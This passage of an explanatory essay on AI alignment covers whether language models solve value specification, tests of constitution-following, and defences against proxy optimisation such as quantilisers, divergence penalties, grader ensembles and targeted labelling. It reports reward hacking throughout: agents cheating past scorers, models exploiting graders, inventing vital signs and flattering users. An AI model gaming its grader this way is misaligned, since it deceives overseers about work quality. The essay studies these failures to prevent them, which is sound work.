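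Rewiring the system in the third step does not improve its understanding of the concept, so the new goal can be no more precise than the concept already in the network. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* suggests repeating the redirection throughout training, with a reward that depends on whether the search has the right target. The reward would then favour refining the concept as the system learned. But designers would need a good specification of the target to compute that reward, and training hard against a poor specification would bring back the problems of an imperfect proxy.

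One commenter, like Ngo, thought developers could simply describe the concept in words. A language model learns to infer what people mean, so it can interpret talk of unicorns without treating them as real. The commenter acknowledged that prompts are fragile, since a document the model reads while working might contain text that changes its behaviour. Engineers might therefore still want to find the concept inside the network to check that the model is using it.

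### Whether language models have solved specification

Matthew Barnett developed a fuller version of this argument when GPT-4 was the leading model. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), he discusses the problem of writing down a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does. People at MIRI had described this problem as difficult, partly because human values are complex. In a 2017 talk, Soares gave the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which keeps fetching water until it floods the room. He attributed the flood first of all to an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about.

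Barnett argues that GPT-4 came close to providing the missing function. Someone can describe an outcome to it in words, ask whether the outcome is good and usually get a sensible answer. This requires more than understanding values, because a system that understood them perfectly might still lie about them or refuse to answer. People could read GPT-4's judgements, and other programs could use them. He expected later models to give such judgements about images and other inputs.

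He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI expected advanced systems to misunderstand people. In a comment a year later, he restated his main point, which was that many people around 2015 had imagined a system that would follow its stated goal to a literal extreme, but current language models usually do what their users mean.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a very capable system to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thinks the difficult part is getting something into a system's *preferences* rather than its predictions. The complexity of human values matters because a complicated target is harder to instil than a simple one, even if the system can describe it. He compared progress in understanding to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, where the bearings might be part of the design but were never the main obstacle.

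One argument for this view is that experience corrects a system's false beliefs but not its bad preferences. A system with a false belief about chemistry will make wrong predictions, and the fault may show up in its other reasoning. A system that does not care about people can be just as good at chemistry. The argument is persuasive for learning from prediction alone, but developers also train models on judgements of their behaviour, which corrects some bad preferences. Those judgements cannot correct a preference that makes no difference to behaviour during training, as CoinRun showed.

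Another reply is that a better world model makes it easier to point to human values, but also easier to point to everything else. Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits to specify and a rival that fits the training data equally well takes 35. If training favours simple goals, so that each extra bit makes a goal half as likely, the rival is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely. A better world model might reduce the two lengths to 15 and 10 bits, but the rival would still be 32 times as likely. The argument depends on how closely real training resembles a preference for short descriptions. It does show that judging how likely a system is to learn the intended goal requires comparing the length of that goal's description with those of its rivals.

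Soares also disputes that answering moral questions well amounts to specifying values. A model may know that someone should call an ambulance for a woman in labour if the car has a flat tyre, but he thinks the difficult part is singling out concepts that remain good targets when a powerful system optimises for them. He thinks people cannot do this directly either, but allows that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for example by specifying a process for working out what is worth pursuing. If that process relied on a model's imperfect picture of human reflection instead of on careful people, it might produce much worse results, because small errors could accumulate over a long chain of reasoning.

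Barnett considers it unreasonable to require moral judgement far better than an ordinary person's. Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "human values". One commenter suggested that Barnett means the answers people give when asked, whereas people at MIRI mean the conclusions humans would reach after much longer and better-informed reflection. GPT-4 could give many of the answers people give, but this is weaker evidence about whether it could reach those conclusions, since nobody knows the correct ones to check it against.

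Commenters also debated what GPT-4 added. One critic pointed out that a short program could already telephone a randomly chosen person and ask what is good, and that nobody would call that a solution. Another commenter replied that a person on the telephone would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model built into the system could read its whole plan and follow its reasoning. For most practical purposes this is a large improvement, because it makes checking every step of a plan affordable, which no firm could pay people to do.

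A program that asks a language model whether each plan is good, and keeps the plan with the best answer, is using the model as a scorer and optimising against a goal representation. Some critics of Barnett's argument objected that the model's answers are still a proxy shaped by what people approve of. In the strawberry example, a pointer that was nearly right on almost every plan still failed under a wide enough search. Reward models built from language models also have errors that a search could exploit. For example, Fein and colleagues measured a preference for wrong answers that a user had suggested.

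Barnett's argument is therefore strongest where optimisation is moderate. If the firm asks a current model for a useful report, the model will rarely misunderstand the request, and the firm doesn't need to write out everything it cares about. This is progress on specification, and earlier writers gave it too little weight. But it doesn't show that the model's judgement would remain reliable if another system searched through millions of reports for the one the model rated highest.

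### Whether understanding carries over into behaviour

Some defenders of language models question the distinction between predicting values and preferring them. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts what people want. On this view, if training reliably changes what a model does across many situations, that is evidence that developers have some control over its motives. Calling the model "only a predictor" is a strong claim about its inner workings, and it does not follow from the model's initial training on prediction. Another commenter replied that current models lack most of what makes up human wanting, and that "only a predictor" is simply a reminder that a model outputs probabilities for the next token.

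Experiments can make progress on the question without settling what counts as wanting, by comparing what a model shows it knows with what it does. The small models that Mishra and colleagues trained on questions whose answer was always A sometimes worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could very probably have explained why nobody wanted them to. Both cases support the view that a system can understand the intended goal without pursuing it, although neither shows how often this happens.

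### Models trained on written constitutions

Developers now rely on plain-language pointers when they train models. Anthropic trains its Claude models with a document that describes the character and values it wants them to have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules with good judgement, and the company mostly prefers judgement. According to *Claude's new constitution*, this is because a model that meets many new situations has to apply broad principles, since rules can give bad results in cases their writers did not foresee. Anthropic keeps firm rules for a few kinds of high-stakes behaviour.

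This approach depends heavily on concepts the model already has. *Living constitutions* (2026) observes that the current document favours broad values such as wisdom and virtue, and offers considerations instead of defining those values. If the model's concept of wisdom is close to the writers', a few words can convey a great deal. If it differs, little in the document would reveal the difference.

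*SpecEval* (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against published descriptions of how models should behave. One model wrote test prompts for each statement in a document, a second answered them and a third judged whether the answers complied. Anthropic's models did best, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time. In the main comparison, the answering model and the judge came from the same developer, so the test measured whether a developer's document, model and judge were consistent. It could miss a misunderstanding that the model and the judge shared.

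*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* describes a harder test. It divides Anthropic's document into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197, and uses an AI agent to pressure models over many turns of conversation. A separate search looks for failures within a single exchange. In preliminary results from this line of work, the violation rate was 4.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 2.9% for Opus 4.6 and 1.9% for Sonnet 4.6.

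These low rates are good evidence that developers can get models to act on broad written values most of the time, even when another model is trying to make them fail. They count against the idea that such a model understands its instructions but is indifferent to them. They do not show how much the constitution contributed, because newer models also differ in other parts of their training, and only Anthropic could run the comparison that would separate its effect from theirs. The auditor's search was also limited, and a wider one might find failures more often.

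### What else changes when a model learns a value

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested whether developers can train one value into a model without disturbing others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained copies of four open models, each copy on a single value. For 49 of the values, they used two methods, training on pairs of better and worse responses and training to imitate responses that expressed the value. They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values supported different actions.

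Their measure compares how often a model follows a value before training, *a*, with how often it does so afterwards, *a*′:

effect = (*a*′ − *a*)/(1 − *a*) if *a*′ is at least *a*, and (*a*′ − *a*)/*a* otherwise.

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half of the remaining gap and scores 0.5, while a fall from 60% to 30% scores −0.5. Training on a value consistently increased how much models followed it, and also changed how they treated values that were not part of the training.

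Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these side effects in advance. A standard measure of similarity between the values' written descriptions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the observed effects, though it should have helped if training on one value mainly affects values with similar meanings. The best methods reached 0.45 by comparing the models' internal activations on responses that supported or opposed each value. Much remained unpredicted, since a measure that treats a pair of values the same way in both directions could reach at most about 0.89.

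This suggests that describing a value in words may not be enough to point training at it. Even if the description identifies the intended value and training instils it, other values may change in ways the description did not suggest. However, the result of 0.05 applies to one automatic way of comparing short texts. People who thought carefully about the values, or a capable language model, might predict the side effects better, but the study did not compare them with this method.

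The study also gives some support to the idea of shared concepts. For each model, Liu and colleagues measured how similar its internal representations of the 66 values were to one another. These patterns of similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.84 across models and training methods. If one model represents honesty and fairness as similar, for example, the others tend to as well. Wentworth and Lorell hope to explain this kind of convergence, but the result is not a test of their theorem. All four models came from two families and learned largely from human writing. Their representations could also match one another and still differ from people's.

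*Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) suggests that some of these internal representations are coarse. It used activations from five models to predict which of two conflicting priorities a response would favour, including for pairs the predictor had not been trained on. The predictor's average score for each model was between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did well when a protective value conflicted with helpfulness or with the user's autonomy, and worse when two protective values conflicted. The internal direction seemed to capture the broad contrast between protecting people and doing what they ask more than the differences between forms of protection.

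The finer distinctions may exist elsewhere in these networks, where a simple predictor would miss them. But if engineers aimed a system at this particular direction, its target would be something like "be protective". The system could satisfy that by refusing a request, warning the user or reporting the user to someone else, and the target would give it little basis for choosing between them.

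## Ways to limit the damage from a flawed goal representation

The firm may never have a grader, or a concept inside its system, that is right about every report. It can still limit how hard the system optimises, correct the grader where optimisation will test it, have the system treat marks as evidence, or build a system that does not search for high marks. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues similarly sorts fixes by whether they make the evaluator less crude, restrain optimisation, or manage how the system and its evaluator adapt to each other.

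### Choosing at random from the best options

A *quantiliser* picks at random from the best options instead of always picking the very best. Its designers choose a fraction *q* and a distribution of options they trust, such as the reports a competent analyst might write. The quantiliser ranks the options by proxy score and draws one from the top *q* of the distribution. At *q* = 1 it imitates the analyst. As *q* approaches zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose only reports the analyst might write.

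The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the method in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The quantiliser discards every option below the cut and scales up the probabilities of the rest, so no option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If options have hidden costs that are never negative, this guarantees that the expected cost is at most 1/*q* times its value under that distribution, even if nobody knows which options carry the cost. For example, if the expected cost under the trusted distribution is 0.001 and *q* = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected cost is at most 0.1.

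Best-of-*n* has a similar bound, because it makes no option more than *n* times as likely. Selecting the best of 100 reports therefore also limits the expected harm to 0.1. But if scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, while a random draw from the top 1% averages 2.67. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same limit on expected harm gets a higher expected score than this random draw.

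The choice of *q* matters in the faulty strawberry pointer example, where 30% of plans produce a real strawberry, which scores 0.95, and 0.1% produce a perfect fake, which scores 1.

| *q* | Average proxy score | Chance of a real strawberry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.286 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 0.950 | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.951 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.955 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 1.000 | 0% |

The score rises all the way down the table, so it gives no warning of the collapse. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, makes the same criticism, that reducing *q* seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error.

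That estimate matters a great deal. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true value into the proxy score and a hidden part. If the hidden part is never positive and averages at least −*k* in the demonstrations, a quantiliser's expected true value is at least

average proxy score − *k*/*q*.

For normally distributed scores at *q* = 0.03, the average proxy score is 2.27. The guarantee is then 1.94 if *k* is 0.01, but −1.07 if *k* is 0.1.

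The guarantee also holds only if the proxy errs in one direction. If the hidden part can be hugely positive as well as hugely negative, the demonstrations might look fine on average because large hidden benefits in low-scoring options offset large hidden losses in high-scoring ones. A quantiliser discards the low-scoring options, so it loses those benefits but keeps the losses. Carey proves that in this case only pure imitation has any guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee always comes from either imitation or full optimisation, rather than from anything in between.

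Carey tested quantilisers in three simulated environments. The proxies rewarded a car for being far to the right, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for scoring points, even those earned by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited all three proxies and did badly on the true objective. Quantilisers did better than reinforcement learning in all three environments, but they clearly beat imitation only with the hopping robot, at *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation with the car and the pinball player, even though pinball was the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee. The quantilisers learned from a limited set of demonstrations and only approximated the intended distribution.

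*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the method to agents that sometimes observe a false reward. Suppose 100 of 10,000 states report a reward of 1 but have a true reward of 0. A maximiser may settle in one of them and get no true reward. The paper's rule sets a threshold of 0.9, and the agent picks at random from the states that report a reward above it, then stays in the one it picked. If there are at least 1,000 such states, the chance of picking a false one is at most 10%, so the agent's expected true reward is at least 0.81. The bound is weaker if the agent cannot stay in a rewarding state and has to spend much of its time travelling.

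According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. One reason is that the factor 1/*q* compounds with each choice. An agent that makes ten separate choices at *q* = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, whereas choosing one complete plan at *q* = 0.1 makes it at most 10 times as likely. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to build successors that are also quantilisers. MIRI is more hopeful, since a quantiliser would tend not to hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. A firm could sample 10,000 reports and choose randomly among the best 100, but this is harder for long tasks. A reply in the comments on a newsletter post by Forethought calls training a quantiliser an open problem.

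### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

Developers more often restrain reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error in the reward and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the best policy's true value grows without limit as the penalty weakens. But with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn a very high average reward while hardly moving from the original policy.

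For example, suppose the original system produces outputs that score above *t* with probability 1/*t*³. A new system produces outputs that score above *t* with probability 10/*t* and otherwise behaves like the original.

| Threshold *t* | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |

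The penalty for the second system is close to zero, even though all of its gain comes from outputs that the original would almost never write. If the high scores of those outputs are due to error, true value hardly improves.

Kwa and colleagues point out that other policies also score well. Training might instead raise both the score and the divergence, possibly with real improvement. Capping the reward would rule out the failure. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence fixed. Once scores are very high, a system can raise them further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and giving up quality elsewhere lowers its score only slightly.

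Their tests suggest that current reward models are not vulnerable in this way. If a model wrote the highest-scoring strange text from their automated search 1% of the time, its KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and its average reward by only about 0.03, so a KL penalty would easily deter it. Even so, they do not attribute the success of training on imperfect rewards to the penalty alone.

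A KL penalty limits how far a system's behaviour moves but not in which direction. Limiting how much a prompt can be edited does not reliably control even the distance. Wahi points out that a one-line instruction can change behaviour greatly, while a long one can change it very little. However, people can read an edited prompt and undo the changes.

### Correlated proxies and a different penalty

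Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's *Correlated Proxies* starts from how a proxy performs under a reference policy, such as typical human driving. It requires the proxy and the true reward to have a positive correlation *r* over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. The proxy need not be accurate anywhere else. The paper then penalises the *χ² divergence*, which is the average, over what the new policy does, of

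(new frequency / old frequency) − 1.

The reason for this choice is a short inequality. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy then equals *r* times the true reward plus √(1 − *r*²) times an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1. A change of policy can raise the average of such an error by at most √χ². Therefore

gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)] / *r*.

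With *r* = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

The χ² divergence is far more sensitive than KL to rare outputs that become common. In the heavy-tailed example, the χ² divergence is about 100,000 for the first system and 100 million for the second, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. The inequality requires the proxy's variance to be finite.

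Laidlaw and colleagues also compare how often each policy visits each state, instead of comparing its choices in each state. Suppose a robot's first step determines which of two buildings it spends the next 1,000 steps in, and the reference policy chooses the second building 1% of the time. A robot that always chooses the second building differs from the reference in one action, so the KL divergence between their actions averages only about 0.005 nats per step. But it spends nearly all its time in a building the reference rarely enters, so the χ² divergence between their state visits is about 99. Kwa and colleagues note that a KL penalty on visited states would still be weak against heavy tails, so the choice of divergence matters too.

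Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in training a language model on human feedback. It generally prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty on actions. However, the guarantee depends on *r*, and estimating *r* requires some measurements of the true reward. The guarantee is also only relative to the reference policy, which must already be reasonably good.

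### Stopping or changing the proxy

If a proxy works for a while before it fails, designers could replace it in that time. Neth discusses a procedure that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved would reach the best feasible state. At each point, the designers work out how much true utility a unit of resources would add if spent on each feature. They include only the features where it would add the most and the least in the proxy, and hold everything else fixed. If a company's resources do most good when spent on community well-being and least when spent on advertising, the optimiser moves resources from advertising to well-being until the ranking changes, and the designers then choose a new pair.

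Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that. He also considers the proof's compactness assumption too restrictive.

Neth's less demanding procedure, "chill optimisation", requires people to know only whether things are getting better or worse. They optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, then look for a better proxy and start again. This can end far from the best state, and might make things slightly worse if utility falls immediately. Karwowski's stopping rule doesn't require people to observe changes in true utility, but it does need an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

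It can be hard to tell whether utility is falling. Some effects arrive late, and some declines have causes other than the optimiser, such as a natural disaster. An average can also hide the damage, as it did for the language models that became more likely to invent facts while their gold scores rose. The procedure also assumes that an AI system will let people switch it off. Neth thinks ensuring this is probably easier than finding the right proxy for every state.

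### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

The firm could also change the score itself by training several graders and using their average mark or their lowest. Suppose three graders give one report 80, 81 and 79, and another 95, 94 and 60. The second report has the higher average, but the firm would choose the first if it used the lowest mark. This pessimistic rule protects against quirks that only some of the graders have.

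It doesn't protect against errors they share, which neither averaging nor taking the lowest mark removes. If each grader's error has a variance of 1 and any two graders' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of an average over *k* graders has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*.

With ρ = 0.5, five graders reduce the variance to 0.6, and adding more can't reduce it below 0.5. In the earlier example with normal errors, five graders would raise the expected true value of the highest-scoring of 100 reports from 1.77 to 1.98. An unlimited number would raise it only to 2.05, compared with 2.51 for a perfect grader.

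Recent audits suggest that proxies often share errors. Users' wrong suggestions swayed all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026, and neither proxy in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* penalised sycophancy. Neth also notes that every proxy in a set can omit a feature that nobody can measure.

Pessimism can also mean lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adapts a technique called random network distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of a second network with random weights. The first network makes larger errors on inputs unlike those it trained on, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an input is. Researchers have used this error to encourage agents to explore. The paper instead subtracts it from the score, which makes best-of-*n* less likely to choose an unfamiliar response.

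The paper proves that this improves on ordinary best-of-*n* in a simplified model, which it does not claim is realistic for language. The method should help most when the grader errs mainly on unusual responses. It would do little to reduce padding that was already common, and it could penalise an excellent report for being original.

### Training data that break a known correlation

Designers can add examples that separate a misleading feature from the intended goal, as the randomly placed coins did in CoinRun, but only if they have noticed the correlation. Such corrections can go too far, as seems to have happened in the newer reward models that give long answers lower scores. Fixing one bias can also strengthen another. For example, penalising length can favour flattery, since flattering answers are sometimes shorter.

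### Fresh labels on what the optimiser will produce

To find unknown errors, the firm could have experts mark more reports, but it matters a lot which reports they mark. If one report in 1,000 contains an exploit, a random sample of 100 has a 90% chance of missing it, yet a system trained on the grader's marks might use the exploit constantly. Developers therefore often train the system, label its new outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat the cycle. Each round requires more labels and another training run.

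Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, try to choose better examples before the final training begins. They bound the true reward that a system loses by training on a corrected judge instead of on the truth:

loss ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the judge's remaining error.

Here β is the strength of optimisation. The variance is measured over the examples chosen for labelling. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of an output's probability after training to its probability of being chosen for a label. If an exploit could make up half of a trained system's outputs but only 1 in 1,000 of the labelled examples, the factor is at least 500.

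Dandapanthula and colleagues' method, *envelope sampling*, minimises the worst possible coverage factor. It starts with the outputs a system would produce after training on the uncorrected judge, then samples the less probable ones more often, so that the sample includes exploits that training on a slightly different judge would have favoured. The method assumes that the true reward and the corrected judge are fairly close to the original judge, which they acknowledge is usually impossible to verify.

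In one experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge that scored these notes rewarded completeness, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another model use those labels to revise the judge's instructions, and then trained the note-writing model on the revised judge's scores.

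| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, judge revised using ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, judge revised using envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Eight well-chosen labels prevented most of the damage, but quality was only 0.007 higher than before training. The reference was a model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than a physician, and any mistake it shared with the judge would not show up in these results.

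The second experiment used trivia questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The model initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising against a judge that the researchers had told to reward agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary samples, the rate was still above 33%, but after the same number on envelope samples it fell to 2.1%. Labelling every answer took about 450 envelope draws, compared with more than 14,000 ordinary ones. The ratio between these closely matches the theoretical prediction of roughly 1 divided by the original rate of wrong answers.

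The trivia test is also much easier than real writing. It had only 116 possible answers, so the researchers could have labelled them all. A firm cannot list every possible report, so it has to hope that a correction learned from a few examples will carry over to others. Its experts must also be able to recognise the error.

### Treating the score as evidence

A system might be safer if it treated its score as evidence of what people want, and inferred which intended objectives would have led its designers to choose that score. Suppose the firm designed its grader without considering padding. The grader's marks would then be good evidence about ordinary reports, but weak evidence about whether the firm likes padded ones. A system that reasoned this way would avoid padding, or ask the firm about it, even if the grader gave it a high mark.

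Such a system also has a reason to let people overrule it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 with probability *p* and −20 otherwise, doing nothing is worth 0, and the system can ask a person to approve the plan first. In the last column, the person gives the wrong answer 20% of the time.

| Probability that the plan is good | Act without asking | Ask someone who is always right | Ask someone who is sometimes wrong |
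|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 |

Asking a person is far better than acting alone when the system is 60% confident, but at 90% it is worthwhile only if the person is reliable enough. This is a simple version of the *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The system defers to people because it expects to learn something from them, so it defers less as it becomes more confident.

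That confidence may be mistaken. Suppose the system assumes that each mark equals a report's quality plus random error, but the people who give the marks all add 3 points for padding. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, then after 10,000 marks each for padded and unpadded reports, the system would estimate that padding improves quality by 3 points, give or take about 0.14. It would have little reason to check whether the firm wants padding, and asking the same people would only reinforce the error.

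The designers could tell the system that the raters may share a bias, but it would then remain uncertain no matter how many of their marks it saw. To reduce that uncertainty, it would need other evidence and an account of how that evidence relates to what the firm wants. Writing this account raises the pointing problem again. If the designers write that approval reveals value, a sufficiently confident system may pursue approval. Arbital's system that studied human brains failed in a similar way, because it kept learning more about the wrong target.

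### Avoiding a search against a grader

All these methods still have the system look for options that score well. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues against this in his essay *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022). He considers designs in which one part of a system searches for plans that another part, the grader, will rate highly. The searching part does better at its task whenever it finds a plan that the grader overrates. If the grader is a simulation of a person, for example, a plan might score well because its description manipulates that person. Turner doubts that anyone can build a grader without such weaknesses, so he thinks these designs will fail however good the grader is.

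Turner contrasts two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about whether their mother *judges* that they work hard. Only the second child has a reason to look for ways to fool her, even if both know equally well how to do it. He concludes that designers should aim for a system that values the intended goal itself rather than good evaluations.

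Capable planning still requires some evaluation of plans. A child who cares about learning must predict, with some error, whether practising problems or rereading the textbook would teach more. If the child compared a million study plans and chose the one predicted to teach the most, the optimiser's curse would apply just as it does when a separate grader evaluates the plans.

Turner's distinction still affects how a system treats an overrated plan. The plan is a success for a system that wants high marks but a mistake for one that wants to learn, so the second system has reason to distrust and check plans that look too good, and to limit its search. It can also use its values to think of a few promising plans instead of scanning every possible one. In the strawberry example, even the faulty pointer did little harm when the system considered only ten plans.

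This defence can limit performance because a system that considers few plans may miss very good ones, which gives developers a reason to widen the search. A wider search also makes rare errors in the system's own predictions matter more, and checks help only if they do not share those errors.

The proposal also leaves open how to produce a system with the right values. Developers would probably still train it with rewards, labels or written principles. This is compatible with Turner's argument, because a reward can shape what a system values without becoming the thing it values. But CoinRun shows that even a correct reward can produce a different goal, and OpenAI's agents spent days trying to get their cheats past a scorer. To follow Turner's advice, developers would need a way to tell during training whether a system was learning to care about good reports or about good marks. Both lead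 to the same behaviour until the system finds a report that the grader overrates.
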